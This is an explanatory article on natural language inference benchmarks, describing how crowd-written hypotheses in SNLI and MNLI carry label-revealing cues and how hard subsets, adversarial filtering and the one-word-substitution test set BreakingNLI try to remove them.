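# Test sets that remove shortcut cues from natural language inference, and what the falls in accuracy show

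## The entailment task and the wording that gives answers away

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise, which it must take as true, and a hypothesis, and it labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Entailment means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction means that the two conflict, and neutral covers everything else. Older papers call the task recognising textual entailment (RTE). Entailment in this task is looser than logical entailment, because the hypothesis only has to be something that a typical person would conclude is most likely true after reading the premise.

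*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) includes some randomly chosen pairs from its dataset, and three of them illustrate the labels. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport." "An older and younger man smiling" is neutral with respect to "Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor", because the men may be smiling at something else. "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" contradicts "The man is sleeping."

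Researchers have treated natural language inference (NLI) as a broad test of language understanding, because a system that labels such pairs reliably has to handle quantifiers, tense, ambiguity and ordinary knowledge of the world. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes the view of Yoav Goldberg, who later helped make the BreakingNLI test set, that solving NLI perfectly would take human-level understanding of language. But a high score is evidence of such understanding only if the system needs both sentences to find the answer. In 2018 two research groups found that the wording of the hypothesis alone gives away the label for much of the standard data. Researchers soon built test sets that remove such cues, including "hard" subsets of the standard tests and BreakingNLI, which changes one word of a known sentence. Models scored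 lower on these sets, often much lower, and interpreting those falls requires knowing how people wrote the original data.

### Who wrote SNLI and MNLI, and how

The early RTE challenge datasets held fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network well. Bowman's group made one with 570,152 pairs, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), by paying about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Each worker saw a premise, nearly always the caption of a Flickr photo, but not the photo itself, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Each premise yields one hypothesis per label, which keeps the labels balanced, so blind guessing is right about 33% of the time. In the example given to workers, the premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", the true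 caption was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch".

For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four workers each chose a label in addition to the person who wrote the hypothesis. The gold label, which counts as correct, is the label that at least three of the five chose. About 2% of these pairs had no majority and are left out of scoring. On another 6.8%, the majority disagreed with the writer, so even these checked labels contain some noise.

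SNLI is limited to descriptions of photographs. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) repeated the procedure on ten kinds of English text, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and transcribed telephone calls. The resulting dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. Only five of the ten genres appear in its training data, so it has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" test set from the other five. Annotators agreed with one another about as often as on SNLI, but models were much less accurate. ESIM, a leading neural model of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI and about 72% on MNLI.

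### Two sentences, one event

Suppose the premise is "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis is "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean." They conflict if they are about the same boat, but both can be true if they are about different boats. Bowman and colleagues chose to assume that both sentences describe the same event. Without that assumption, hardly any sentences would contradict each other, apart from universal claims. But the assumption also means that a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts one about what somebody had for lunch, since no single event is both. They reduced this problem by tying both sentences to one photograph.

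Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, give a plainer example. Under SNLI's convention, "The president visited Alabama" and "The president visited Mississippi" contradict each other. In strict logic, and in the older RTE datasets, the pair is neutral, because a president can visit both states. Any test that swaps one word for another relies on SNLI's convention. A man can hold a saxophone and an electric guitar at once, so saying he holds one contradicts saying he holds the other only if we assume that a caption names whatever is most prominent and would therefore have mentioned both.

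It is less clear how far the convention extends. Annotators seem to label a hypothesis a contradiction when it replaces something in the caption (with another ocean or another instrument, for example), but neutral when it only adds something. The caption about the smiling men mentions no cats, but four of the five annotators labelled the pair neutral and the fifth chose entailment. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) therefore goes too far in describing SNLI as a closed world, in which any prominent thing that the caption leaves out is absent from the scene.

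Williams and colleagues expected the convention to cause disagreement in MNLI, where no photograph identifies the event. To their surprise, it caused very little after they had done some piloting of the instructions.

### The habits of people who write hypotheses

Workers who must write a true, a possible and a false sentence for each of many captions fall into habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called the patterns these habits leave in the wording "annotation artifacts". These patterns predict the label, so a model can pick the label without making the inference.

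One of their examples shows three habits. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", leaves out the people's sex and other details. The neutral hypothesis adds that she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", a purpose the premise doesn't mention. The contradiction adds "not": she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

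To find such words across the whole training set, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label, or class:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(word, class) = \log \frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\; p(class)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. An uninformative word therefore has a PMI of zero, and a word that is more common under the label than overall has a positive PMI. With three equally common labels, the maximum is log 3, about 1.1, which a word reaches if it occurs under only one label.

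In Román Jaimes's counts of the SNLI training data, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction, so its PMI with that label is the maximum, 1.1. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions, which gives a PMI of 0.95. For "man is", the share is 36% and the PMI is 0.08. But under the raw formula, a word that occurs only five times, by chance always in contradictions, also scores 1.1. Gururangan and colleagues guarded against this by adding 100 to the raw counts, which lowers that word's score to about 0.03 but leaves "nobody is" at about 1.0.

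In contradictions, the method identified negations such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", as well as "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Poliak and colleagues found the same words and took them as a sign that workers rarely bothered to write subtle contradictions when they could say that the person in the photo was sleeping. Entailments tend to use generic words, such as "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar and "outdoors" for a beach, and vague quantities such as "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses tend to add adjectives ("tall", "sad"), superlatives ("favorite") and reasons introduced by "because". Negation is also linked to contradiction in MNLI, where Williams and colleagues found that 48% of pairs containing a negation are contradictions, compared with about a third of pairs overall.

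Length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, whereas 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Adding a purpose to make a hypothesis neutral also makes it longer, while an easy way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailments, every word of the hypothesis already occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% for the other two labels.

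No single one of these words helps a model much, since even the five most typical of contradiction each occur in at most 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions and 7.6% of MNLI's. Artifacts also don't make individual items wrong, as "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict a caption about a boy in a pool. The problem is in the dataset as a whole, where "nobody" almost never appears under another label.

Some of the habits may come from the instructions. The example that every SNLI worker saw changes dogs to "animals" and a field to "outdoors", and it makes a neutral caption by adding the purpose "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues suspected that this primed the workers, but they had no comparison group that worked without the example. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) provides such a comparison for two question-answering datasets. When the instructions contained no examples, the dominant pattern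 in what workers wrote became substantially less common. That makes priming in SNLI likely, though nobody has repeated SNLI's collection without the example.

### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

A hypothesis-only classifier, which is trained and tested without the premises, shows how well these cues together predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the two MNLI test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

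Poliak and colleagues reached the same finding in parallel, with a neural network that encodes the hypothesis as a vector.

| Accuracy without the premise, 2018 (%) | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label (Gururangan and colleagues) | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Neural encoder (Poliak and colleagues; development sets for MNLI) | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

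The classifier's 67.0% accuracy on SNLI overstates the share of items solvable by artifact, because some of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Under the crude assumption that the classifier either has a decisive cue or guesses at random among the three labels, that accuracy implies a usable cue in about half of SNLI's items. The same calculation gives roughly three in ten for MNLI.

Poliak and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets, and on six it beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, the two for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. In five others, people only judged existing pairs, and the classifier learned nothing useful on three of those. This fits the idea that writing hypotheses to fit a label introduces the cues. But on a dataset of automatically generated statements about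 the participants in an event, the classifier scored 86.6%, better than the best published system that used both sentences (80.6%). Many of these statements are like "Experts were sentient", which anyone can label without a premise because experts are people. A hypothesis-only score can therefore reflect knowledge of the world as well as the writers' quirks, and the score alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

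The 2018 figures describe the datasets, which have not changed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in MNLI's hypotheses and got 54.3% accuracy. The result depends somewhat on the classifier. On SNLI, Román Jaimes got 61.6% with a small pre-trained network, while Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, got 72% with BERT, a larger one.

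Proebsting and Poliak tested whether language models would write hypotheses with fewer giveaway cues than crowd workers had. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B almost exactly the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Without the premises, BERT still labelled between 86% and 96% of the new hypotheses correctly. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 hypotheses. Careless workers therefore do not fully explain the cues. Asking for a definitely false caption seems to produce the same few answers from both people and models, although language models may also be more repetitive than people in general.

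### Relations between words

Some cues overlap with real inference. "Animal" predicts entailment in SNLI because workers wrote it in place of "dog", and a dog is an animal. A model that answers "entailment" on such a pair may have learned that "animal" usually appears in entailed sentences, or it may have learned that dogs are animals. To tell which, a test-builder has to control which word changes and how the old word relates to the new one. Most of these substitutions use one of four relations.

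| Relation | Meaning | Example | Usual label when one word replaces the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Words with the same meaning | sad, unhappy | Entailment |
| Antonyms | Words with opposite meanings | wet, dry | Contradiction |
| Hypernym | A more general term | "wine" for "champagne" | Entailment from champagne to wine; neutral from wine to champagne |
| Co-hyponyms | Different kinds of one thing | saxophone, electric guitar | Contradiction, given the same-event convention |

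These relations usually come from WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy from general to specific. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2017) extracted about 3.7 million pairs of co-hyponyms from it, but only 6,617 pairs of antonyms. Co-hyponyms need care because two words that share a hypernym, or more general term, are not necessarily mutually exclusive. For example, singers and guitarists are both musicians, and one person can be both a singer and a guitarist.

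### The models that recur

The older results come from neural networks that learned NLI almost entirely from SNLI or MNLI. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) introduced one of these networks in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. It matches each word with related words in the other sentence, compares the matches and adds up the results, ignoring word order. It scored 86.3% on SNLI, matching the best system at the time. The researchers noticed that their model and its rivals often failed when the correct label depended on one word. For example, all of them labelled "A woman closes her eyes as she plays her cello" as entailing "The woman has her eyes open."

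ESIM, from *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016), also aligns words across the two sentences, but first runs each sentence through a recurrent network, which processes words in order. KIM, by Chen and colleagues, adds WordNet to ESIM by supplying the relation between each pair of aligned words as an extra input. Their motivating example pairs a lady in a wheat field with a person in a corn field. A model trained without examples that pair "wheat" with "corn" has little basis for relating the two words, but WordNet lists them as co-hyponyms. Adding WordNet raised accuracy on SNLI's own test set by only 0.6 points.

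BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) are networks pre-trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Researchers then fine-tune them, or train them further, on NLI pairs. Prompted language models, the newest kind, are usually not fine-tuned this way. They receive the two sentences with an instruction to answer with one of the three labels.

By November 2026, the best of the prompted models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried, OLMo 3 32B, reached 89.3% on MNLI, slightly ahead of a fine-tuned RoBERTa at 87.8%. Grok 4.7, which reasons at length before it answers, got 71.8% on a sample of 400 items, about the same as ESIM in 2017. Grok and ESIM are unlikely to be equally good at inference. A model trained on MNLI probably learns its annotators' conventions along with the task, while a model given only an instruction doesn't have that training and must infer them.

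## Test subsets chosen because the hypothesis alone does not reveal the label

The simplest way to remove cues from a test set is to discard the items that contain them. Gururangan and colleagues did this with fastText, a classifier they had trained on hypotheses alone. They called the test items it labelled correctly "easy" and the rest "hard". The hard subsets, SNLI-hard and MNLI-hard, therefore contain only original, unedited items by the same crowd workers as the rest of the test set.

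They then trained three models on the full training sets, cues included, and scored each on both parts of the test sets. The models were the Decomposable Attention model, ESIM, and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), which compares every word of the premise with every word of the hypothesis.

| Accuracy (%) | SNLI full | SNLI hard | SNLI easy | MNLI matched full | MNLI matched hard | MNLI matched easy |
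|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 85.3 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 71.3 | 92.6 | 74.1 | 59.3 | 86.2 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 72.7 | 93.4 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 87.6 |

Every model did at least 20 points worse on the hard items than on the easy ones. The results on mismatched MNLI were similar (DIIN got 76.5% overall, 64.4% on hard items and 86.8% on easy ones).

### What the gap measures

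The full score is just the average of the two parts, weighted by their sizes. If $e$ is the share of easy items, the Decomposable Attention scores on SNLI give

$$84.7 = e \times 92.4 + (1 - e) \times 69.4$$

so $e$ is about 0.67, which is fastText's own accuracy on SNLI, as it has to be. On MNLI the share is about 0.55. It follows that the drop, the full score minus the hard score, equals $e$ times the gap between easy and hard. ESIM's drop is almost the same on the two datasets (14.5 points on SNLI and 14.8 on matched MNLI), but its gap is 21.3 points on SNLI and 26.9 on MNLI. The drops look alike only because MNLI has fewer easy items.

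Gururangan and colleagues concluded that most of the models' success comes from the easy items. That is true, but it is weak evidence that the models rely on shortcuts. Easy items make up 67% of the SNLI test set, so a model that was equally accurate on both parts would still get 67% of its correct answers from them, compared with 72% for DIIN. The gap in accuracy between easy and hard items is better evidence, and it also limits how much the models can be relying on shortcuts. A model that always gave fastText's answer would score 100% on easy items and zero on hard ones, whereas DIIN got 72.7% of the hard ones right.

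The gap between accuracy on easy and hard items gives a crude estimate of how often a model relies on cues in the hypothesis. If a model follows fastText's prediction on some fraction of items and is equally accurate on easy and hard items the rest of the time, the gap equals that fraction. It is about a fifth for DIIN on SNLI and a quarter on matched MNLI. These estimates are too high if hard items are also difficult for other reasons, which they probably are.

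Later models can lose less accuracy on the hard subset. *DBR* (2025) presents a training method meant to weaken shortcuts and reports 83.9% on MNLI's development set and 78.0% on its hard subset, a drop of 5.9 points compared with DIIN's 12.9. Those two scores alone don't show how much of the improvement comes from the method and how much from a stronger starting model. Scores on these subsets seem to be scarce for the prompted models of 2026.

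### Hard items still contain cues

The hard subset can still contain cues. FastText always picks a label, so an item can be hard because its hypothesis contains no cue or because it contains a cue that points to the wrong label. Gururangan and colleagues noted, for example, that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it a cue for those labels instead.

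How much the reversed cue matters depends on the training data. A model trained on ordinary SNLI has learned that "no" suggests contradiction, and using that cue lowers its accuracy on the hard subset. The subset is therefore useful for detecting such models, though it is a harsher test than one in which "no" predicts nothing. A model trained on the hard items could learn the reversed cue instead. Deleting the easy items also removes real inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal", so a model trained on the remaining items has less chance to learn them.

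A second weakness is that fastText, a simple classifier, misses cues that stronger ones find. *PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained RoBERTa on SNLI's hypotheses alone and got 71.6% accuracy, compared with fastText's 67.0%. The extra 4.6 points amount to about 14% of the hard subset.

Some cues depend on both the premise and the hypothesis, so no hypothesis-only classifier can find them. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with an artificial version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the pair of code words determined the label. For example, A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, but C with B meant contradiction and E with B meant neutral. No code word reveals the label by itself, but a model given both can label every item correctly without understanding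 any English.

They then looked for a similar effect in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, a net gain of 15% of the items that had been hard, as defined by their own BERT model instead of fastText. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". The noun gives no logical basis for judging the hypothesis, but in the training data, children in captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling at it, so "camera" together with "crying" suggests a contradiction.

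Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is another cue of this kind. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) took 276 easy and 285 hard hypotheses from SNLI and ranked the hypotheses for each premise by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. They labelled the hypothesis with the most overlap as entailment and the one with the least as contradiction. This rule worked better on the hard items than on the easy ones, while RoBERTa was considerably less accurate on the hard items. The samples are small, but the results suggest that removing items whose hypothesis reveals the label can make overlap a more useful cue in the items that remain.

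### Hard items may have bad labels

Wrong gold labels are also more common in the hard subset, because a classifier that has learned the usual patterns will tend to disagree with them. If 5% of SNLI's gold labels were wrong and fastText matched a third of those by luck, wrong labels would make up about 10% of the hard subset and 2.5% of the easy one. That difference alone would produce an accuracy gap of more than seven points, even for a model that used no cues.

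The 5% is only an illustration, but people do find items selected in this way harder, as the next method shows.

### Filtering by machine

fastText looks for cues in words and word pairs. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, wanted a method that would also remove cues nobody had thought of. They studied an algorithm called AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering, which throws out any item whose label is too easy to predict from a neural network's representation of the two sentences. On SNLI it works like this:

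1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random tenth of the training data, then set that tenth aside. Use the resulting network to turn every remaining pair of sentences into a list of numbers.
2. Pick 50,000 pairs at random, train a simple linear classifier on their numbers, and have it predict the labels of all the other pairs. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
3. Give each pair a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
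4. Remove the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the pairs that remain, and stop when fewer than 10,000 reach 0.75.

The repetition matters because removing one set of items changes which patterns the next classifiers can learn. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of items in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining items, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

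The filter reduced SNLI's training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. Unlike Gururangan's group, Le Bras and colleagues retrained the models on the filtered training set before testing them on filtered data, so the models could learn any cues that the filtering had created. They also repeated the filtering with numbers from two weaker networks.

| Accuracy (%) on SNLI's development set | Unfiltered | Random 92,000 training pairs | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
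|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with pre-trained word vectors | 88.7 | 86.0 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa's fall of 30 points has several causes. About four points come from having less training data, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random sample of the same size. Human accuracy fell by 10.3 points, which must be because some items are ambiguous, badly labelled or difficult. If RoBERTa lost as many points for those reasons, about 15 remain. Some of those were lost because the filter used RoBERTa's own representations to choose the items. When the filter used ESIM's representations instead, RoBERTa scored 78.9%, so the size of the fall depends heavily on which model's representations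 the filter uses.

In the examples that Le Bras and colleagues printed, AFLite removed "A man smiles" as an entailment of a caption about a man who smiles behind a food stand. It kept a more interesting entailment, "The people are having a food fight", for a caption about people throwing tomatoes at each other. But it also kept "A man giving a speech", labeled neutral, for a caption about an older gentleman speaking at a podium. Many readers would call that an entailment.

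There is some evidence that the filter removes more than easy items. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered set of 182,000 pairs and tested it on HANS, which uses sentence templates to catch models that rely on word overlap. On one type of HANS item, the model scored 46.3%, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random 182,000 pairs. The benefit did not extend to questions that require world knowledge, on which the model scored slightly higher after training on the random sample (56.4%) than on the filtered set (53.9%).

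Cues remained after filtering. RoBERTa, given only the hypothesis, still scored 48.5% on the most strictly filtered version of the data. Unbalanced labels may account for part of that score, because the filter kept many more neutral items than contradictions.

### If every correlation is an artifact

How much would one have to remove? Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, gave the strictest answer. They argued that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the label. In NLI, each word should appear equally often under all three labels:

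$$p(label \mid word) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Their reason is that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also be sarcastic, so a competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone. A model that judges it this way has learned how reviewers tend to write, which is useful for sorting reviews but, in their view, is no evidence of understanding.

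To show how artifacts arise, they imagined a writer who draws examples from an unbiased source with two labels, but rejects some of them. Whenever a certain word appears with the second label, the writer throws the example away with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the examples with that word, the two labels then survive in the ratio 1 to $1 - r$, so the first label's share is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

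With no bias the share is one half, and it approaches 1 as $r$ approaches 1. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data from the same writers makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

Gardner and colleagues tested each word in SNLI for such a bias with

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0 (1 - p_0) / n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the word's occurrences that fall under one label, $p_0$ is one third and $n$ is the number of occurrences. They set a strict threshold to allow for testing 28,000 words at once, which works out at a $z$ of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times then counts as an artifact if about 57% of its occurrences are under one label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. The test therefore catches words as ordinary as "to" and "for", which lean towards neutral, and "there" and "near", which lean towards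 entailment. A ranking by PMI would miss these because their association with the label is slight.

Even slight associations between words and labels affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time, with no other text. The probability it assigned to entailment was on average 14.7 points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 least linked. The differences were 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledged, so the effect may differ in real sentences.

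If this definition is right, deleting items that contain a few notorious words cannot produce a clean test set. Nearly every common word in a large dataset will be correlated with a label, and deleting every item that contains a strong cue such as "nobody" would remove the word itself. Filtering based on whole items can work better. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI items classed as ambiguous from a model's behavior during training, and far fewer words failed their test for this correlation than in a random sample of the same size. They also considered editing sentences instead of deleting them. Under strong assumptions, which they doubted anyone could meet exactly, edits remove the bias if the label changes half of the time for each word edited. Gururangan's group had similarly suggested in 2018 that balancing the artifacts across labels might be better than eliminating them.

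The definition is stricter than the usual meaning of "annotation artifact" because it would count a correlation as an artifact even if it came from how people normally speak rather than from how crowd workers wrote the dataset. That is reasonable for a test meant to isolate how a model combines words. But practically all large datasets contain artifacts under this definition, so it is more useful to ask how strong the artifacts are than whether they exist.

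### What a hypothesis-only check certifies

Dataset builders now often run a hypothesis-only model as a final check. Saxon and colleagues trained hypothesis-only models on nine datasets, several of them designed to avoid cues in the hypothesis, and a premise-only model on a tenth. On a "debiased" replacement for SNLI, the hypothesis-only model scored 65.3%, compared with 35.5% for always choosing the most common label. The lowest hypothesis-only score, 39.0%, was on a dataset in which people had edited existing sentences to change the label. Saxon and colleagues also trained a multilingual model on English MNLI and tested it on human translations of MNLI-style items into 14 other languages, where it still scored 55.0% from the hypotheses alone. The translations contained none of the English cue words, so the model must have learned patterns in what workers chose to say as well as in how they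 worded it.

PECO looks for patterns in hypotheses that give away the label. It groups hypotheses with similar representations into 50 clusters. If a cluster contains mostly contradictions, for example, its hypotheses share something that reveals the label. The score rises as more clusters are dominated by one label and as that dominance grows. SNLI scored 14, and the hypotheses of the human-edited dataset scored 5.4.

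Saxon and colleagues argued that models given both sentences still rely on shortcuts. Part of their evidence is that these models' answers agree with those of hypothesis-only models, but the agreement figures are hard to accept. For one MNLI test set, they report 32.5% agreement between models that are 88.3% and 59.8% accurate. Two models with those accuracies must both be right, and so agree, on at least 48% of items.

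A more recent dataset shows how a check can pass too easily. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, used GPT-5.2 to write 2,160 items about Southeast Asian culture, which native speakers then reviewed. To remove shortcuts, they kept only items that both a word-counting classifier and DeBERTa, a strong NLI model, got wrong. They put items that survived the first round into a "normal" set and items that GPT-5.2 had to rewrite into a "hard" set. GPT-5.4 scored 89.1 on the English version of the normal set and 77.5 on the hard one. (The scores are F1, which combines how many of a model's answers for a label are right with how many items of that label it finds, averaged over the labels.)

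For the hypothesis-only check, Chomphooyod and colleagues prompted two versions of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to label the hypotheses without the premises. The scores were between 21 and 29, below the 33 that random guessing would give, so the researchers concluded that the dataset is robust against simple annotation artifacts.

The prompted models' low scores without the premise don't show that SEA-NLI's hypotheses lack cues to the label. Nobody had trained these models on the hypotheses, so they had no opportunity to learn which patterns go with which label. Without a premise, the sensible answer to almost any hypothesis is "neutral", and a model that always gives that answer on a balanced set gets an F1 of only 17. A score in the twenties may just mean that the models usually answered "neutral".

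Chomphooyod and colleagues' check with prompted models missed a cue that appears in their own results. A rule that labels the longest hypotheses entailment, those of middle length contradiction and the shortest neutral scored 54 on the hard set, about twice what the prompted models scored. The researchers attributed this to the hard set's labels, which are skewed towards entailment, but a trained classifier could still use hypothesis length to predict the label. A better check would be to train a classifier on the roughly 23,700 hypotheses that GPT-5.2 wrote, before any were filtered out, and test it on the final items. This is especially needed because Proebsting and Poliak found more cues in hypotheses written by language models than in SNLI's.

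### A model that could ignore the premise may still read it

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model could do well without the premise, not that a model given both sentences ignores it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a RoBERTa model ignores the premise after being trained on SNLI in the usual way, with the cues left in.

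The test items came from those that a simple classifier or a hypothesis-only RoBERTa had labelled correctly, since these are the most likely to contain cues. The premise of each item, but not the hypothesis, was then rewritten so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, a caption about a girl walking an ox through a green field. In the new premise she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is now entailed, although any cue in it still points to contradiction.

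The test set has 300 such items made from SNLI, 50 for each possible change of label. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would get nearly all of them wrong, and a simple word-counting model that saw both sentences got only 16% right. RoBERTa got about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set, so it had clearly learned to use the premise even though the training data gave it a way to avoid doing so.

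RoBERTa's accuracy was well below its average on items whose label changed from neutral to entailment. It got only 42% of these right, compared with 90% of those that changed from contradiction to entailment and between 76% and 78% for four other changes. Workers had written neutral hypotheses by adding a reason or an extra detail. RoBERTa seems to have often treated such details as unsupported even after the premise was rewritten to support them, but 50 items are too few to be sure of this explanation.

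Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a hypothesis-only score is a warning sign that models trained on a dataset may ignore the premise, but cannot show that they do. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the experiment to more tasks and datasets, and to prompted models. Its results were less reassuring, because some models still relied on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

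## How BreakingNLI is built by replacing one word

Glockner and colleagues built BreakingNLI by taking premises from the models' training data and changing one word to produce each hypothesis. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar". The rest of the sentence is essentially unchanged, so the label depends on how the two instruments are related. Four years later, Srikanth and Rudinger did the reverse, keeping each hypothesis and rewriting its premise.

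BreakingNLI tests whether models learn such relations from SNLI. Adding WordNet to ESIM, which produced KIM, had barely raised accuracy on SNLI's test set. Either KIM made poor use of WordNet or SNLI's test set rarely requires that kind of knowledge, and it's impossible to tell which from the SNLI score alone. A test in which every item depends on a relation between words is a better way to find out whether models have learned those relations.

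### Where the words come from

Glockner and colleagues first collected lists of words from online resources for people learning English, mainly the websites Enchanted Learning and Smart Words, and sorted them into categories such as drinks, colors and rooms. They then looked for SNLI premises that contained a listed word and replaced that word with a related one.

They replaced the word with a synonym or hypernym to get an entailment, and with an antonym or co-hyponym to get a contradiction. The co-hyponym, as in the electric guitar example, had to be one that rules out the original word when both sentences describe the same event, as SNLI assumes they do.

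BreakingNLI contains a few neutral items, which arose unintentionally when the new word added information, as "champagne" does when it replaces "wine".

Only one of BreakingNLI's 14 categories uses WordNet. It contains 706 pairs of antonyms, or 8.6% of the items. But later papers often describe the whole set as derived from WordNet. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, call the replacements "based on WordNet", and *SherLIiC* (2019), which introduces another inference benchmark, gives a similar description. The mistake may come from a baseline in the BreakingNLI paper, a simple classifier that looks up the original word and its replacement in WordNet and picks a label from their relation.

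The mistake matters most for interpreting KIM's results. If WordNet had supplied all the word pairs, KIM would have received many of the answers as input. Because most pairs came from elsewhere, KIM's score is a fairer test of whether outside knowledge helps. *SherLIiC* also argues that a taxonomy like WordNet's works badly for verbs, whose meaning depends more on context. For BreakingNLI, this objection applies only to the WordNet category, which does include verb pairs such as "sitting" and "standing".

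### What each control rules out

Every replacement word had to occur in SNLI's training set and in the vocabulary of the models' pre-trained word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. A model that gets the saxophone item wrong therefore can't have failed because it had never seen "electric" or "guitar".

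Some replacement words are rare in the training data. "Portugal" occurs in one training example, and "man" occurs in 248,051. The mean is 3,663 examples but the median is 149.5, so half of the replacement words occur in fewer than 150 of SNLI's roughly 550,000 training pairs. The rule that replacement words must occur in the training set applies to each word separately. "Saxophone" and "guitar" may each occur many times in training without one ever appearing in a premise and the other in its hypothesis. This is deliberate, because the test measures whether a model can relate two words it has already learned.

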